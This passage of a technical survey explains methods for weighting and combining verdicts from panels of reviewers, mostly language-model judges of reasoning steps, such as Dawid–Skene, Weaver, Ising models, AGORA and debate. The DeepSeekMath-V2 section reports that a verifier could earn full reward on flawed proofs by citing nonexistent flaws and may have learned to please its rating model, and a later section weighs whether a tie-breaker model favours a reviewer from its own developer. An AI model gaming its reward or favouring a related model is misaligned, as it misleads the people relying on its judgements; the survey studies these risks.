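| A, B and C | 2 | 100% | 99% |
| A and B | 2 | 67% | 94% |
| A and C | 1 | 67% | 84% |
| C only | 5 | 33% | 14% |
| Nobody | 10 | 0% | 2% |

Adding up the first guesses gives 5⅔ wrong steps and 14⅓ correct ones. Reviewer A flagged five steps, which count as four wrong and one correct. A's detection rate is therefore 4 / 5⅔, or 71%, and its false-alarm rate is 1 / 14⅓, or 7%. The same calculation gives rates of 59% and 5% for B, and 76% and 26% for C.

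The next stage applies the log-odds rule, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds. For a step that only C flagged, the starting odds are 5⅔ / 14⅓, or 0.40. Passes from A and B multiply them by 0.32 and 0.43, and C's flag multiplies them by 3.0. The resulting odds are 0.16, a probability of 14%. In the next round, C's estimated detection rate falls to 63% and its false-alarm rate rises to 31%, so its lone flags will count for even less.

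The method lowers C's weight because A and B seldom support its flags. The inference that C is less reliable is sound only under the method's assumptions. The table doesn't prove that C is the worst reviewer, since C might be the only one who can see a certain type of error.

The method requires enough conditionally independent reviewers. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: two rates for each reviewer and the base rate. Two reviewers provide only three numbers for five unknowns, so a panel of two also needs labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with two language models, starting from 400 human-labelled examples, and used a form of shrinkage that favoured accurate reviewers.

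Most reviewers must also be better than chance. If the organiser swaps the labels "wrong" and "correct" throughout and changes every reviewer's rates to match, the model fits the verdicts equally well. Only the assumption that reviewers are mostly right can rule out the reversed version.

If several reviewers make the same mistakes, the method can rate them above more accurate reviewers. Suppose a panel of five judges 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. Three members always give the same verdict, detecting 50% of the wrong steps and flagging 10% of the correct ones. The other two judge independently, and each detects 90% of the wrong steps and flags 2% of the correct ones. If the method starts from the majority vote, it treats the 140 steps flagged by the trio as the wrong ones. It then estimates that the trio detects every error with no false alarms, while each of the better reviewers appears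 to detect only 33% of errors. The weights now favour the trio even more strongly, and further rounds change nothing. Counting the three as one reviewer would prevent this, but an organiser who didn't know they were copies would have no reason to do so, because the estimates would rate all three as excellent.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid and Skene's model with GLAD, which gives each reviewer one ability score and each item one difficulty score. GLAD therefore allows for hard items, but it assumes that a reviewer's two kinds of error are equally likely, which does not fit Llama-3.3-70B well. The paper suggests using either method when kappa between models is below 0.4. That threshold is unreliable for reasoning steps, because kappa can be that low even between two good reviewers when errors are rare.

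*FUSE* (2026) also needs no labels. It measures how far a set of verifiers departs from conditional independence and accounts for this when estimating their quality. It generally did better than unweighted combinations at choosing among a model's answers, and about as well as some methods that use labels.

### Weaver

Methods like these are hard to apply when the reviewers are language models, because some are close to useless and their scores are on different scales. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, a system that addresses both problems but judges whole answers instead of steps. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers to each question, 33 reward models and language-model judges score them, and Weaver picks the answer most likely to be correct.

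Weaver rescales each verifier's scores to between 0 and 1, then uses a few labelled examples to choose a threshold that turns the scores into approvals and rejections. Next it removes verifiers that give nearly the same verdict every time. For example, when between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, it drops any verifier that approves fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them. It then estimates the remaining verifiers' error rates from their agreement with one another, and combines their verdicts with the log-odds rule.

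A case with three reviewers of steps shows how agreement can reveal error rates. The covariance of two reviewers' flags is the share of steps that both flag, minus the product of their separate flag rates. If their errors are conditionally independent,

covariance of reviewers 1 and 2 = *b*(1 − *b*) × (*D*₁ − *F*₁) × (*D*₂ − *F*₂)

Three reviewers give three such equations, and combining them isolates one reviewer:

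(*D*₁ − *F*₁)² = (covariance of 1 and 2 × covariance of 1 and 3) / (covariance of 2 and 3 × *b*(1 − *b*))

If the base rate is 10% and the covariances are 0.036, 0.0144 and 0.009, the right-hand side is 0.64, so reviewer 1's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by 0.8. If this reviewer flags 13% of all steps, its false-alarm rate is 0.13 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 5%, and its detection rate is 85%. The square root could also be −0.8, but the better-than-chance assumption rules out this reversed solution. If reviewers 1 and 2 share mistakes, their covariance is larger, and the formula overestimates their reliability and underestimates reviewer 3's.

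Weaver solves the equations for all the verifiers at once and takes the base rate from labels on about 1% of the questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested it on four collections of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions:

| Way of choosing an answer | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
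| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Choose a correct answer whenever there is one | 91.9% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Weaver scored between 2.4 and 10.1 points higher than a plain average of the same verifiers, depending on the questions and the set of verifiers. The 15.5-point gain over the most common answer doesn't measure the benefit of weighting, because counting answers uses no verifiers.

Preparing the verdicts mattered about as much. Dropping verifiers that mostly approved or mostly rejected raised Weaver's average from 79.4% to 85.2%, and its score on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond from 52.0% to 72.7%. No version of this filter was best on all four collections. Choosing thresholds with a few labels, instead of using 0.5 for every verifier, raised the average from 79.0% to 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and to 87.5% with labels for 5%. More labels brought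 no further gain.

Learning the weights directly from so few labels worked badly. Weighted combinations beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points with full labels, but the accuracy of the supervised methods fell by an average of 20.1% when only 1% of the questions were labelled. With that 1%, logistic regression (a standard method for learning weights from labelled examples) chose a correct answer on the MATH problems 70.5% of the time, worse than taking the first answer without any checking. Weaver does better with the same number of labels because it uses them only for the base rate and the thresholds, and learns the many reviewer rates from unlabelled answers.

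Weaver's gains may not carry over to a panel of strong reviewers. Its verifiers varied in accuracy by about 29 points, so there was much to gain from giving the better ones more weight. Their scores had an average correlation of only 0.03, which suggests that many could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones, since good verifiers tend to agree by being right. Kohli's judges were closer in accuracy and shared many more errors, and reweighting in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* closed little of the gap to an independent panel.

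### Majority, regression and Weaver on layouts

*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares plain majority voting with learned weights on 26 tasks. Each task was to decide whether a room plan or poster matched a description, such as a bedroom with identical nightstands placed symmetrically. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 short programs per task to check layouts by measuring things like distances and overlaps. A user labelled about ten layouts, and the researchers tested four ways of combining the programs' verdicts on 100 layouts per task.

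The table gives ordinary F1 scores, where 1 is perfect and a matching layout is the positive class.

| Method | 13 room tasks | 13 poster tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Best program on the labelled layouts | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Weaver | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Weaver had or tied for the best score on 18 of the 26 tasks. Logistic regression was the best method on four tasks and the worst on nine, and using as many as 50 labels didn't reliably improve how it compared with Weaver.

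Regression beats the majority vote on posters because of two tasks, where it scored 0.93 and 0.95 and the majority scored 0.06 and 0.20. On the other eleven, the majority averaged 0.70 and regression 0.64. Zhang and colleagues found that a majority vote fails when most of the programs reject good layouts. Weights can correct this by favouring the few programs that accept them, but otherwise ten labels add more noise than information.

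Weaver also had an advantage unrelated to its weights. Its original filter failed on these tasks, so Zhang and colleagues gave it a stronger one that kept only programs that performed well enough on the labelled layouts. They describe this filter as part of the Weaver method. Comparing Weaver with a majority vote among the same filtered programs would have been more informative.

The ranking changed when the reviewers of the layouts were four language models instead of programs. Weaver then scored below the plain majority in three of four comparisons and tied in the other. On room plans that the models read as text, for example, Weaver scored 0.25 and the majority 0.49. Language models are poor at judging spatial arrangements, so these panels may not have met the requirement that most reviewers be better than chance.

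### Modelling the dependence

Another approach is to include the correlations between reviewers in the model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this with the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring magnetic particles tend to align. For a panel, the model has a term for each reviewer and another for each pair, so the log-odds can change when two particular reviewers flag the same step.

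Suppose two reviewers each detect 60% of wrong steps and flag 5% of correct ones. If they were independent, two flags would multiply the odds of an error by 144. But if both reviewers flag the same 50% of wrong steps and the same 3% of correct ones, two flags multiply the odds by only 50 / 3, or about 17. If 10% of steps are wrong, the probability of error after two flags is then 65%, instead of the 94% implied by independence. In log-odds, the evidence is −1.13 when neither reviewer flags the step. Each flag adds 2.74, and the pair term subtracts 1.54 when both reviewers flag it.

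The pair terms disappear from the final rule only if the dependence has the same form for wrong and correct steps. The rule is then an ordinary weighted vote, but its weights and threshold still account for the correlation.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding reviewers can't always make up for a false assumption of independence. In their example, every reviewer is better than chance, but on items with one of the two true labels, reviewers nearly always agree, and occasionally almost all of them are wrong. A rule that assumes independence treats that agreement as decisive. If half of the items have that label and almost all reviewers are wrong on 20% of those, the rule errs on 10% of all items, however large the panel is. A rule that accounts for the pattern of dependence can bring the error rate close to zero.

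They tested the models with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks:

| Task | Plain majority | Weights assuming independence | Same dependence for both labels | Dependence differs by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

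Allowing for dependence between reviewers improved results more than weighting alone on every task, but it took 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items because the number of unknowns grows quickly. For six reviewers, the model that assumes independence has 13 unknowns and the fullest model has 43. None of the three tasks involved checking reasoning, and the table doesn't include the best single judge. The theory also describes an ideal rule that uses the true dependence, which has to be estimated in practice.

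### AGORA and small sets of graded scores

When reviewers give graded scores to only a few items, the main difficulty is the number of unknowns to estimate. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's model estimates 20 separate probabilities for each reviewer. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) cuts this to five by using the fact that the scores are ordered. Four numbers describe how strictly the reviewer uses the scale, and one describes how sharply its scores rise with quality. AGORA gives little weight to a reviewer whose scores barely depend on quality. It estimates separate weights for each aspect of quality, such as coherence and relevance, because a reviewer may judge one well and another poorly.

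Ahn tested 100 random panels of five language models on summaries, dialogue and translations. The scores below are rank correlations with human ratings, first for sets of 50 items and then for the full sets, which have 360 to 19,725 items.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 → 0.543 | 0.715 → 0.703 | 0.441 → 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 → 0.561 | 0.702 → 0.717 | 0.420 → 0.438 |
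| AGORA | 0.545 → 0.568 | 0.728 → 0.729 | 0.450 → 0.439 |

Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the plain average on all three sets with 50 items, but better on all three with the full sets. AGORA beat both methods at either size, though by small margins.

These results matter less for reviewers who only flag or pass, because Ahn proves that AGORA's statistical advantage over Dawid and Skene's method disappears when there are only two possible verdicts and two underlying states. AGORA also assumes that judges are independent once quality is known. It still beat the average in most panels with two models from the same family, but the average contains the same shared errors, so this comparison can't show that AGORA removes them.

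Ahn's analysis of when weights are worth estimating applies more widely. In a simplified model, the accuracy lost by using equal weights grows with the square of the variation in reviewers' reliability. Halving the variation therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter, and estimated weights then need about four times as many items to outperform equal ones.

### What verdicts alone can establish

All the label-free methods assume something about how reviewers' errors are related. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without such an assumption, the verdicts alone are consistent with any base rate from 0% to 100%, even though the base rate is easier to estimate than the status of each step.

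If every pattern of flags were equally common among wrong and correct steps, the panel would produce the same data whether 1% or 99% of steps were wrong. Assuming that wrong steps receive at least as many flags as correct ones doesn't rule this out, because the two groups could still receive equally many. In that case, the flags on a single step would also be no evidence of whether that step is wrong.

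Labels make the verdicts informative again, even with no limit on dependence. If a reviewer flags a share *m* of all steps, detects at least a share *a* of wrong steps and passes at least a share *c* of correct ones, then

(*m* + *c* − 1) / *c* ≤ base rate ≤ *m* / *a*

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three older language models that flagged toxic text. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of 1,000 items, detecting 79.5% of the toxic ones and passing 87.1% of the others. The formula put the share of toxic items between 49.7% and 70.7%, and the true share was 65%. Allowing for sampling error in all three models' detection and pass rates widened the range to 46.8–74.4%.

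Keeping only the number of flags per item would have widened the original range to 34.8–73.1%, because the count does not distinguish GPT-4's verdicts from those of Claude-2, which detected only 34.5% of toxic items. An organiser should therefore store each verdict under the reviewer's name, even if the panel uses a plain majority.

### Labels needed, and when to use equal weights

The table gives rough requirements. The figures for log-odds weights come from the calculation above and the others come from the experiments, so a different panel may need more.

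| Method | Labelled items | Unlabelled items | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None, except to set the threshold | None | Weak reviewers outvote strong ones |
| Log-odds weights | About 60 wrong and 300 correct | None | Counts shared evidence twice |
| Logistic regression | More than 50 | None | Fits noise in small samples |
| Dawid–Skene | None with three or more reviewers | More than 50 for five-point scores | A correlated group takes over |
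| Weaver | About 10 | 100 or more | Fails if most reviewers are poor |
| Ising models | None | 1,000 to 3,000 for six reviewers | Too many unknowns |
| AGORA | None | About 50 | Keeps errors that all reviewers share |

"None" means that the method can produce weights without labels, but those weights may not be trustworthy. Chen and colleagues' result implies that checking the assumptions always requires some labelled steps. With only 50 labels, it is better to use them to remove useless reviewers and test the panel's decisions than to estimate a weight for every reviewer.

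Equal weights are safer when reviewers have similar error rates, when labels are scarce, or when the organiser suspects that several reviewers share mistakes but can't measure how many. They are also safer when the material changes often, because weights learned on Olympiad proofs may be wrong for medical arguments. Equal weights are a poor choice when one reviewer is far better than the rest, or when most reviewers make the same kind of error, as the checking programs did on the two poster tasks.

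In other cases, the organiser can fit the weights on some labelled solutions and test them on the rest. Each method should use its own best threshold, since weights change the scale of the total. If the weighted rule doesn't clearly reduce the harm from errors on the test solutions, the plain count is preferable because it is easier to explain and less likely to fail when a reviewer changes.

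## Resolving disagreements between reviewers

Weights describe how far to trust each reviewer in general, but a dispute concerns one particular step, and a closer look at that step can often settle it. The organiser has five options, roughly in order of cost:

1. Confirm that the flaw a reviewer reported is real.
2. Run a test whose result depends on who is right.
3. Show the reviewers one another's reasons and ask them to judge again.
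4. Call an adjudicator, a further reviewer or procedure that settles the case.
5. Leave the step undecided.

The last option costs the panel nothing, but someone else then has to investigate the step or manage without it.

### Disagreement as a warning

Reviewers can disagree sharply even when their average score is high. In *VERDICT*, Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) use this disagreement to decide whether to trust a step in a system that answers questions about images. At each point, a model writes three candidates for the next step, and three reviewers score each candidate from 0 to 1. The visual reviewer checks the step against the image, the logical reviewer checks whether it follows from the earlier steps, and the contextual reviewer checks whether it keeps to the question.

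Suppose the three scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.7, the same as for scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, but in the first case the logical reviewer has serious doubts. VERDICT pulls each score towards the others:

adjusted score = (mean of the other two adjusted scores + λ × original score) / (1 + λ)

The number λ sets how strongly a reviewer's original score counts towards its adjusted score. Sinha and colleagues chose 1.5 for the visual reviewer, 1.0 for the logical one and 0.8 for the contextual one. A program finds the adjusted scores by solving three equations, and the reviewers never see one another's scores, although Sinha and colleagues describe the result as the equilibrium of a game. VERDICT accepts a step if the mean adjusted score is above 0.6 and the average distance from that mean is below 0.1. In the example, the adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77, and their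 average distance from the mean is 0.11, so VERDICT rejects the step. If all three scores were 0.7, they would not change and the step would pass.

Adding the three equations shows that the adjustment preserves the mean weighted by λ, which is 0.718 in the example. The paper's main text wrongly states that it preserves the plain mean, which rises from 0.700 to 0.708. If the visual reviewer had given the 0.3 instead, the plain mean would fall to 0.66, so the adjustment can move a reasoning step closer to the 0.6 threshold or further from it.

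Ordinary variance also distinguishes the two sets of scores, at 0.08 for the first and zero for the second. The adjustment adds information about which reviewer disagrees. When one reviewer gives 0.3 and the other two give 0.9, the average distance is 0.120 if the low score comes from the visual reviewer, 0.109 if it comes from the logical one and 0.100 if it comes from the contextual one. The variance of the original scores is the same in all three cases.

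Sinha and colleagues compared several ways of using the same three reviewers on six sets of questions about images:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No verification | 66.31% |
| Majority vote | 67.13% |
| Reject steps with high variance | 67.65% |
| Plain mean | 68.70% |
| VERDICT | 70.15% |

VERDICT beat the plain mean by 1.45 points, while the variance filter did worse than the mean. But the settings can matter more than the formula. On one of the six sets, almost removing the 0.6 threshold raised VERDICT's accuracy from 59.0% to 68.7%, although 0.6 was the best threshold on the other five.

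VERDICT can drop a contested step because it usually has two other candidates. A panel that reviews a finished argument has no alternative steps to choose from. If its members are specialists, the lone dissenter may be the only one able to see an error, and adjusting that score towards the others would hide it. For such a panel, a wide spread of scores is a better reason to investigate a step than to reject it.

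### Which steps deserve another check

An extra check is wasted if it can't change the decision. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* contains a short proof of when it can. Suppose seven reviewers decide by majority, and the organiser replaces one of their votes with the result of a new check. The count changes by at most one, so the decision can change only if the vote was 4–3. More generally, if *m* flags are enough to reject a step, replacing one vote can change the decision only when the panel has raised *m* or *m* − 1 flags.

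In the main experiment, seven language models judged 3,241 programs, and the extra check ran about a fifth of each program's tests. The vote was 4–3 on 16.2% of the programs.

| Policy | Programs tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 0% | 82.44% |
| On 4–3 votes, replace a random vote | 16.2% | 84.26% |
| On 4–3 votes, replace a vote from the majority | 16.2% | 85.62% |
| Best single judge | 0% | 87.16% |
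| Tests alone | 100% | 87.60% |

When the tests' result replaces a majority vote, it decides every 4–3 case. A randomly chosen vote belongs to the majority only four times in seven, so replacing one at random gives four-sevenths of the gain.

The tests alone still did better than any version of the panel. They took 49 milliseconds per program, compared with 5.7 seconds for one judge's verdict, so an organiser with a check like this should run it on everything and let it overrule the vote. Saving checks for close votes makes sense when each check takes a lot of time or money. These tests also had the unusual advantage that they could never reject a correct program, because they came from the full set of tests that defined correctness.

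Close votes accounted for 199 of the panel's 569 errors. The other 370 came from votes of 5–2 or wider, which a single replaced vote can't overturn. In some of these cases, the whole panel may have failed for the same reason, such as relying on the same faulty source.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, analyse such failures with an exact model of nine voters. Each voter is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases there is a shared failure, and each voter is wrong 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how misleading the evidence is. The table, calculated from their model, gives the chance that the majority is wrong for each size of vote.

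| Vote | Voters 80% wrong in a shared failure | Voters 90% wrong in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6–3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7–2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8–1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9–0 | 10% | 24% |

In the first column, a 5–4 vote is by far the riskiest, so checks should go to close votes. In the second, a unanimous vote is riskier than a 5–4 vote. When Krishnamaneni and Kurni checked about a quarter of the cases in that second situation, 10.0% of decisions were still wrong if they checked 5–4 and 6–3 votes, 9.4% if they chose cases at random, and 6.7% if they checked the riskiest votes first, starting with the unanimous ones.

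The organiser can't tell from vote counts which column applies, so they should also check a random sample of unanimous steps and record how many are wrong. The checker needs to use different evidence from the panel's. In the milder situation, a checker that always failed when the panel did would leave 11.8% of decisions wrong even if it checked every case, compared with 11.6% without any checks.

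In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) try to identify risky decisions without using known answers, including decisions on which most judges agree. Their risk score rises when the panel is nearly undecided between two answers, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the pattern of the other judges' responses, or when judges change their preference after the answers are reordered or the grading instructions change. On the multiple-choice collection MMLU, the panel was wrong on 23.0% of all items, but on only 6.2% of the half that the score rated safest. With the best of four simpler measures, the error rate in the safest half was 7.9%. The score wouldn't rise if every judge firmly held the same false belief, whatever the wording, so it doesn't replace random checks.

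### Confirming a reported flaw

A flag usually comes with a reason, and checking that reason is easier than searching the step for errors again. Under the any-flag rule, the earlier panel of three equally good reviewers would reject about 94 of 100 wrong steps and 128 of 900 correct ones. Suppose a further reviewer checks these 222 flagged steps and confirms 90% of the real flaws and 20% of the imaginary ones. The panel would then reject 84 wrong steps and 26 correct ones. A majority vote of the original three reviewers would reject only 65 of the wrong steps.

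Confirming a flag also catches cases where a reviewer correctly flags a step but gives a bad reason, which was common among the models that Kong and colleagues tested. A panel that recorded only the flag would send the author to fix the wrong thing.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built this second check into the training of a mathematical model. They first trained a verifier to read a proof, list its flaws and give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The training rewarded the verifier only for scoring close to the experts, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof even if the flaws it listed didn't exist. They therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed flaws existed and whether they justified the score.

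They then used both kinds of check to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses the proof several times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes several second-level checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that survives checking, the proof receives full marks.
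5. In all other cases, the organisers discard the proof or send it to human experts.

Only one analysis out of many may find a subtle flaw, so the votes that matter are on whether that flaw is real rather than on whether the proof is correct. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

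They also report that the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. That gain is hard to interpret because the second model both measured the quality and supplied the reward during training. The verifier may have learned partly to write analyses that this model rates highly, whether or not they are better.

The person or model confirming a flag should decide both whether the flaw exists and whether it makes the step wrong. Kong and colleagues' experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. They reviewed each proof in full because the first error is often trivial.

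A second review that covers only flagged steps can remove flags but not add them, so it cannot improve the detection rate. The second-level reviewer in *ScalePRM* (2025) is therefore prompted to check both whether steps marked wrong are really wrong and whether steps marked correct contain missed errors, and to consider trying a different method from the first reviewer's. Reviewing every step marked correct takes much more work, so an organiser might do this only for a random sample and for the steps on which everything else depends.

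### Finding a test that separates the two sides

When a flag survives confirmation but other reviewers still reject it, the organiser needs evidence that both sides would accept. *VeriHarness* describes a way to find it. A model attempts a task ten times. A verifier built on the same model then compares the attempts, finds a claim on which they differ, and chooses a check whose result depends on which version is right.

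In the paper's example, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025 from its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million and cite a draft, while a third gives 120 million and cites the final report, so a vote would choose 100 million. Rereading the draft would only confirm that it contains that figure, which nobody disputes. The verifier instead checks the version history, which shows that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is correct.

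The value of a check is the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty:

value = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the check

If two answers seem equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit, the amount of information in a fair coin toss. Rereading the draft provides zero bits, and checking the version history provides one bit because it settles the question. The verifier estimates these values informally. If the evidence contradicts every answer and doesn't establish a new one, the claim stays open.

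In ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at banking, law and consulting tasks, 74% of disputed claims had a correct version in at least one attempt, but the most common version was correct for only 47%. Even values that were the same in every attempt were wrong 34% of the time. In the revenue example, all three attempts gave the figure in dollars, although the source was in euros.

A separate process therefore looks for errors in unanimous claims. It recalculates values from the original data, compares labels with the source, and checks whether all the attempts left out something the task required. With Opus, the average score over five benchmarks was 49.6 for a single attempt and 50.4 for a majority vote. Resolving disputes and revising the work raised it to 54.3, challenging unanimous claims raised it to 52.6, and doing both raised it to 56.1. Access to the source files explains only part of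 the gain, since a verifier with the same files and tools but without the procedure scored 53.1 when it also revised the work.

The process for checking unanimous claims never overturned a correct one, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result while the error lay in a later step. A panel that checks unanimous steps should therefore test the claim the argument uses, as well as the numbers behind it.

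### Letting reviewers exchange reasons

If no test is available, reviewers can read one another's reasons and judge again. Doing so ends their independence, so the organiser should store their first verdicts beforehand. Two studies from 2026 give different impressions of how much discussion helps.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat a claim and the evidence for it. A sceptic looked for missing support, an advocate looked for reasons to accept the claim, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every detail. They answered separately, then read the first-round arguments and answered again. A fixed rule combined their final verdicts.

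On six collections of claims, the panel's scores ranged from 8.5 points above a single model's to 4.4 points below. Three of the six differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The single model was GPT-5 mini, so the comparison mixes the effect of discussion with the difference between the models. Compared with another model, the panel's 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

Ji's more informative measurements come from inside the panel, where second-round arguments usually stayed very close in meaning to the first-round ones. The advocate's and expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86, so the panel often had two votes for the same mistake. The sceptic's veto applied only when no two members agreed, so those two votes could settle the case first. Accuracy on a collection of scientific claims also ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on who spoke first.

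The panel was mostly just stricter than the single model. On one collection, its detection rate was 10.7 points higher and its false-alarm rate 6.7 points higher. An organiser can get much the same effect with less computation by lowering the single model's threshold for raising a flag.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, studied groups of four small models that solved mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions over five rounds of discussion. They split the gain over a majority vote into three parts:

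gain = *H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *V* × *L*

*H* is the share of questions on which the vote is wrong but at least one member has the right answer, and *R* is the share of those that discussion corrects. *N* is the share of questions on which no member starts with the right answer, and *I* is the share of those that discussion solves. *V* is the share of questions on which the vote is right, and *L* is the share of those that discussion makes wrong.

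Suppose the vote is right on 80% of questions, and a minority of reviewers is right on another 10%. If discussion leads the panel to adopt 40% of those correct minority answers, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. If discussion also overturns 5% of the correct votes, accuracy falls by 4 points, and the panel gains nothing overall unless it solves some of the remaining questions.

To measure the effect of discussion, Zhao and colleagues applied the same final procedure, a vote followed by a judge, to the answers from each round. It was right 76.45% of the time before any discussion, 78.34% after two rounds and 78.52% after three. Discussion added about 2 percentage points, nearly all of it by the second round. On one set of mathematics problems, however, all four groups of one model finished with lower accuracy than their initial vote, even though they had correct minority answers to recover.

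A second experiment tested whether models respond to good reasons or merely to repetition. Zhao and colleagues fixed a model's question, its first answer and the list of candidate answers, and changed only the messages from its peers. Three messages in favour of the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. Repetition alone could explain this, since three messages for a wrong answer might have been just as persuasive. The researchers also compared correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, with the stated answers removed. The correct explanations left the models more favourable to the right answer in all four comparisons.

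| | Ji | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this evidence support the claim? | What is the answer to this problem? |
| Members | One model in three roles | Four copies of one model, in some groups with slightly altered weights |
| What a peer can add | Another reading of the same text | A line of reasoning that the others lacked |
| Comparison | A different single model | The same group before discussion |
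| Result | From +8.5 to −4.4 points | About +2 points on average |

The two results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues chose some of their groups so that different members would get different questions right, while the members in Ji's study had the same evidence and often made the same mistakes. Discussion is more likely to help when one reviewer has found something the others can check, such as a counterexample or an overlooked condition. It is unlikely to help when reviewers disagree only about how strict to be.

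A panel can sensibly start with one exchange of reasons on each disputed step. Every reviewer should receive the same reasons at the same time, without names or vote counts, and a reviewer who changes a verdict should identify the argument that caused the change. The organiser can then use labelled steps to count how many verdicts the exchange changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong.

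### Calling an adjudicator

The simplest adjudicator is a third reviewer who votes only when two others disagree. Fox, Markham and colleagues used this arrangement in *One note in three* (2026) to audit AI scribes, programs that write a medical note from a consultation. An earlier search had found 5,898 possible errors in 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each examined every possible error, with instructions to refute it if they defensibly could, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed.

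The two models agreed on 86.2% of the possible errors, with a kappa of 0.44, so the third model judged only the 812 on which they disagreed. The outcome is the same as a majority vote of all three, but with 86% fewer calls to the third model.

GPT-5.4, the tie-breaker, has the same developer as GPT-5.5, one of the two reviewers, so Fox and colleagues recorded which reviewer it sided with. It agreed with Claude 531 times and with GPT-5.5 281 times. These totals don't rule out favouritism, because GPT-5.4 upheld only 195 of the 812 disputed errors and Claude was usually the reviewer refuting them. Going by the published totals, it upheld about 25% of the errors that only GPT-5.5 had accepted and about 18% of those that only Claude had accepted. The difference could be chance, but it is in GPT-5.5's favour. An organiser should therefore compare, for each reviewer, how often the tie-breaker upholds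 the errors that only that reviewer accepted, and it is safer to choose a tie-breaker from a third developer.

The instruction affected the share of possible errors confirmed far more than the tie-break did. Under the strict instruction, Claude alone confirmed 9.3% of a sample of 1,295 possible errors, and the full panel confirmed 10.3%. When Fox and colleagues told Claude instead to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79.0%. Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing the panel's decisions, and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 confirmed errors. They judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, though these came from a group that the panel had rated important. The strict instruction therefore led to few false alarms but made the panel discard real errors.

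If two reviewers apply different standards, a tie-breaker only adds a third. The organiser should first settle what counts as an error, then give the tie-breaker a specific question, such as whether a theorem's conditions hold.

An adjudicator can also weigh arguments instead of casting a vote. In one part of Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues' *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI systems on scientific work, three models criticise a proposed hypothesis over three rounds, and its author replies. A language model then judges the exchange against written criteria, without counting the reviewers' votes, and the researchers review every result. This design suits disputes in which one reviewer has a strong objection and the rest have none, if the adjudicator is able to judge the objection.

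*VeriHarness* takes the useful precaution of starting its adjudicator in a new session, with the task, the attempts and the records of evidence but without the earlier conversations. The adjudicator can uphold a finding, overturn it or leave it unresolved.

### Leaving a step undecided

Some disputes aren't worth settling. An expert is worth calling only if the expert's time costs less, on average, than the cheaper of passing the step and rejecting it. Even for the most uncertain step and an expert who is always right, the organiser should never pay more than

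(false-alarm cost × miss cost) / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

With the earlier losses of 10 minutes for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, the limit is about 9 minutes. Experts spent about 16 minutes a step on Hard2Verify, so at that speed the organiser should choose the decision with the smaller expected loss without consulting an expert. If both losses were ten times as large, the limit would be 91 minutes, and an expert would be worth consulting on many disputed steps.

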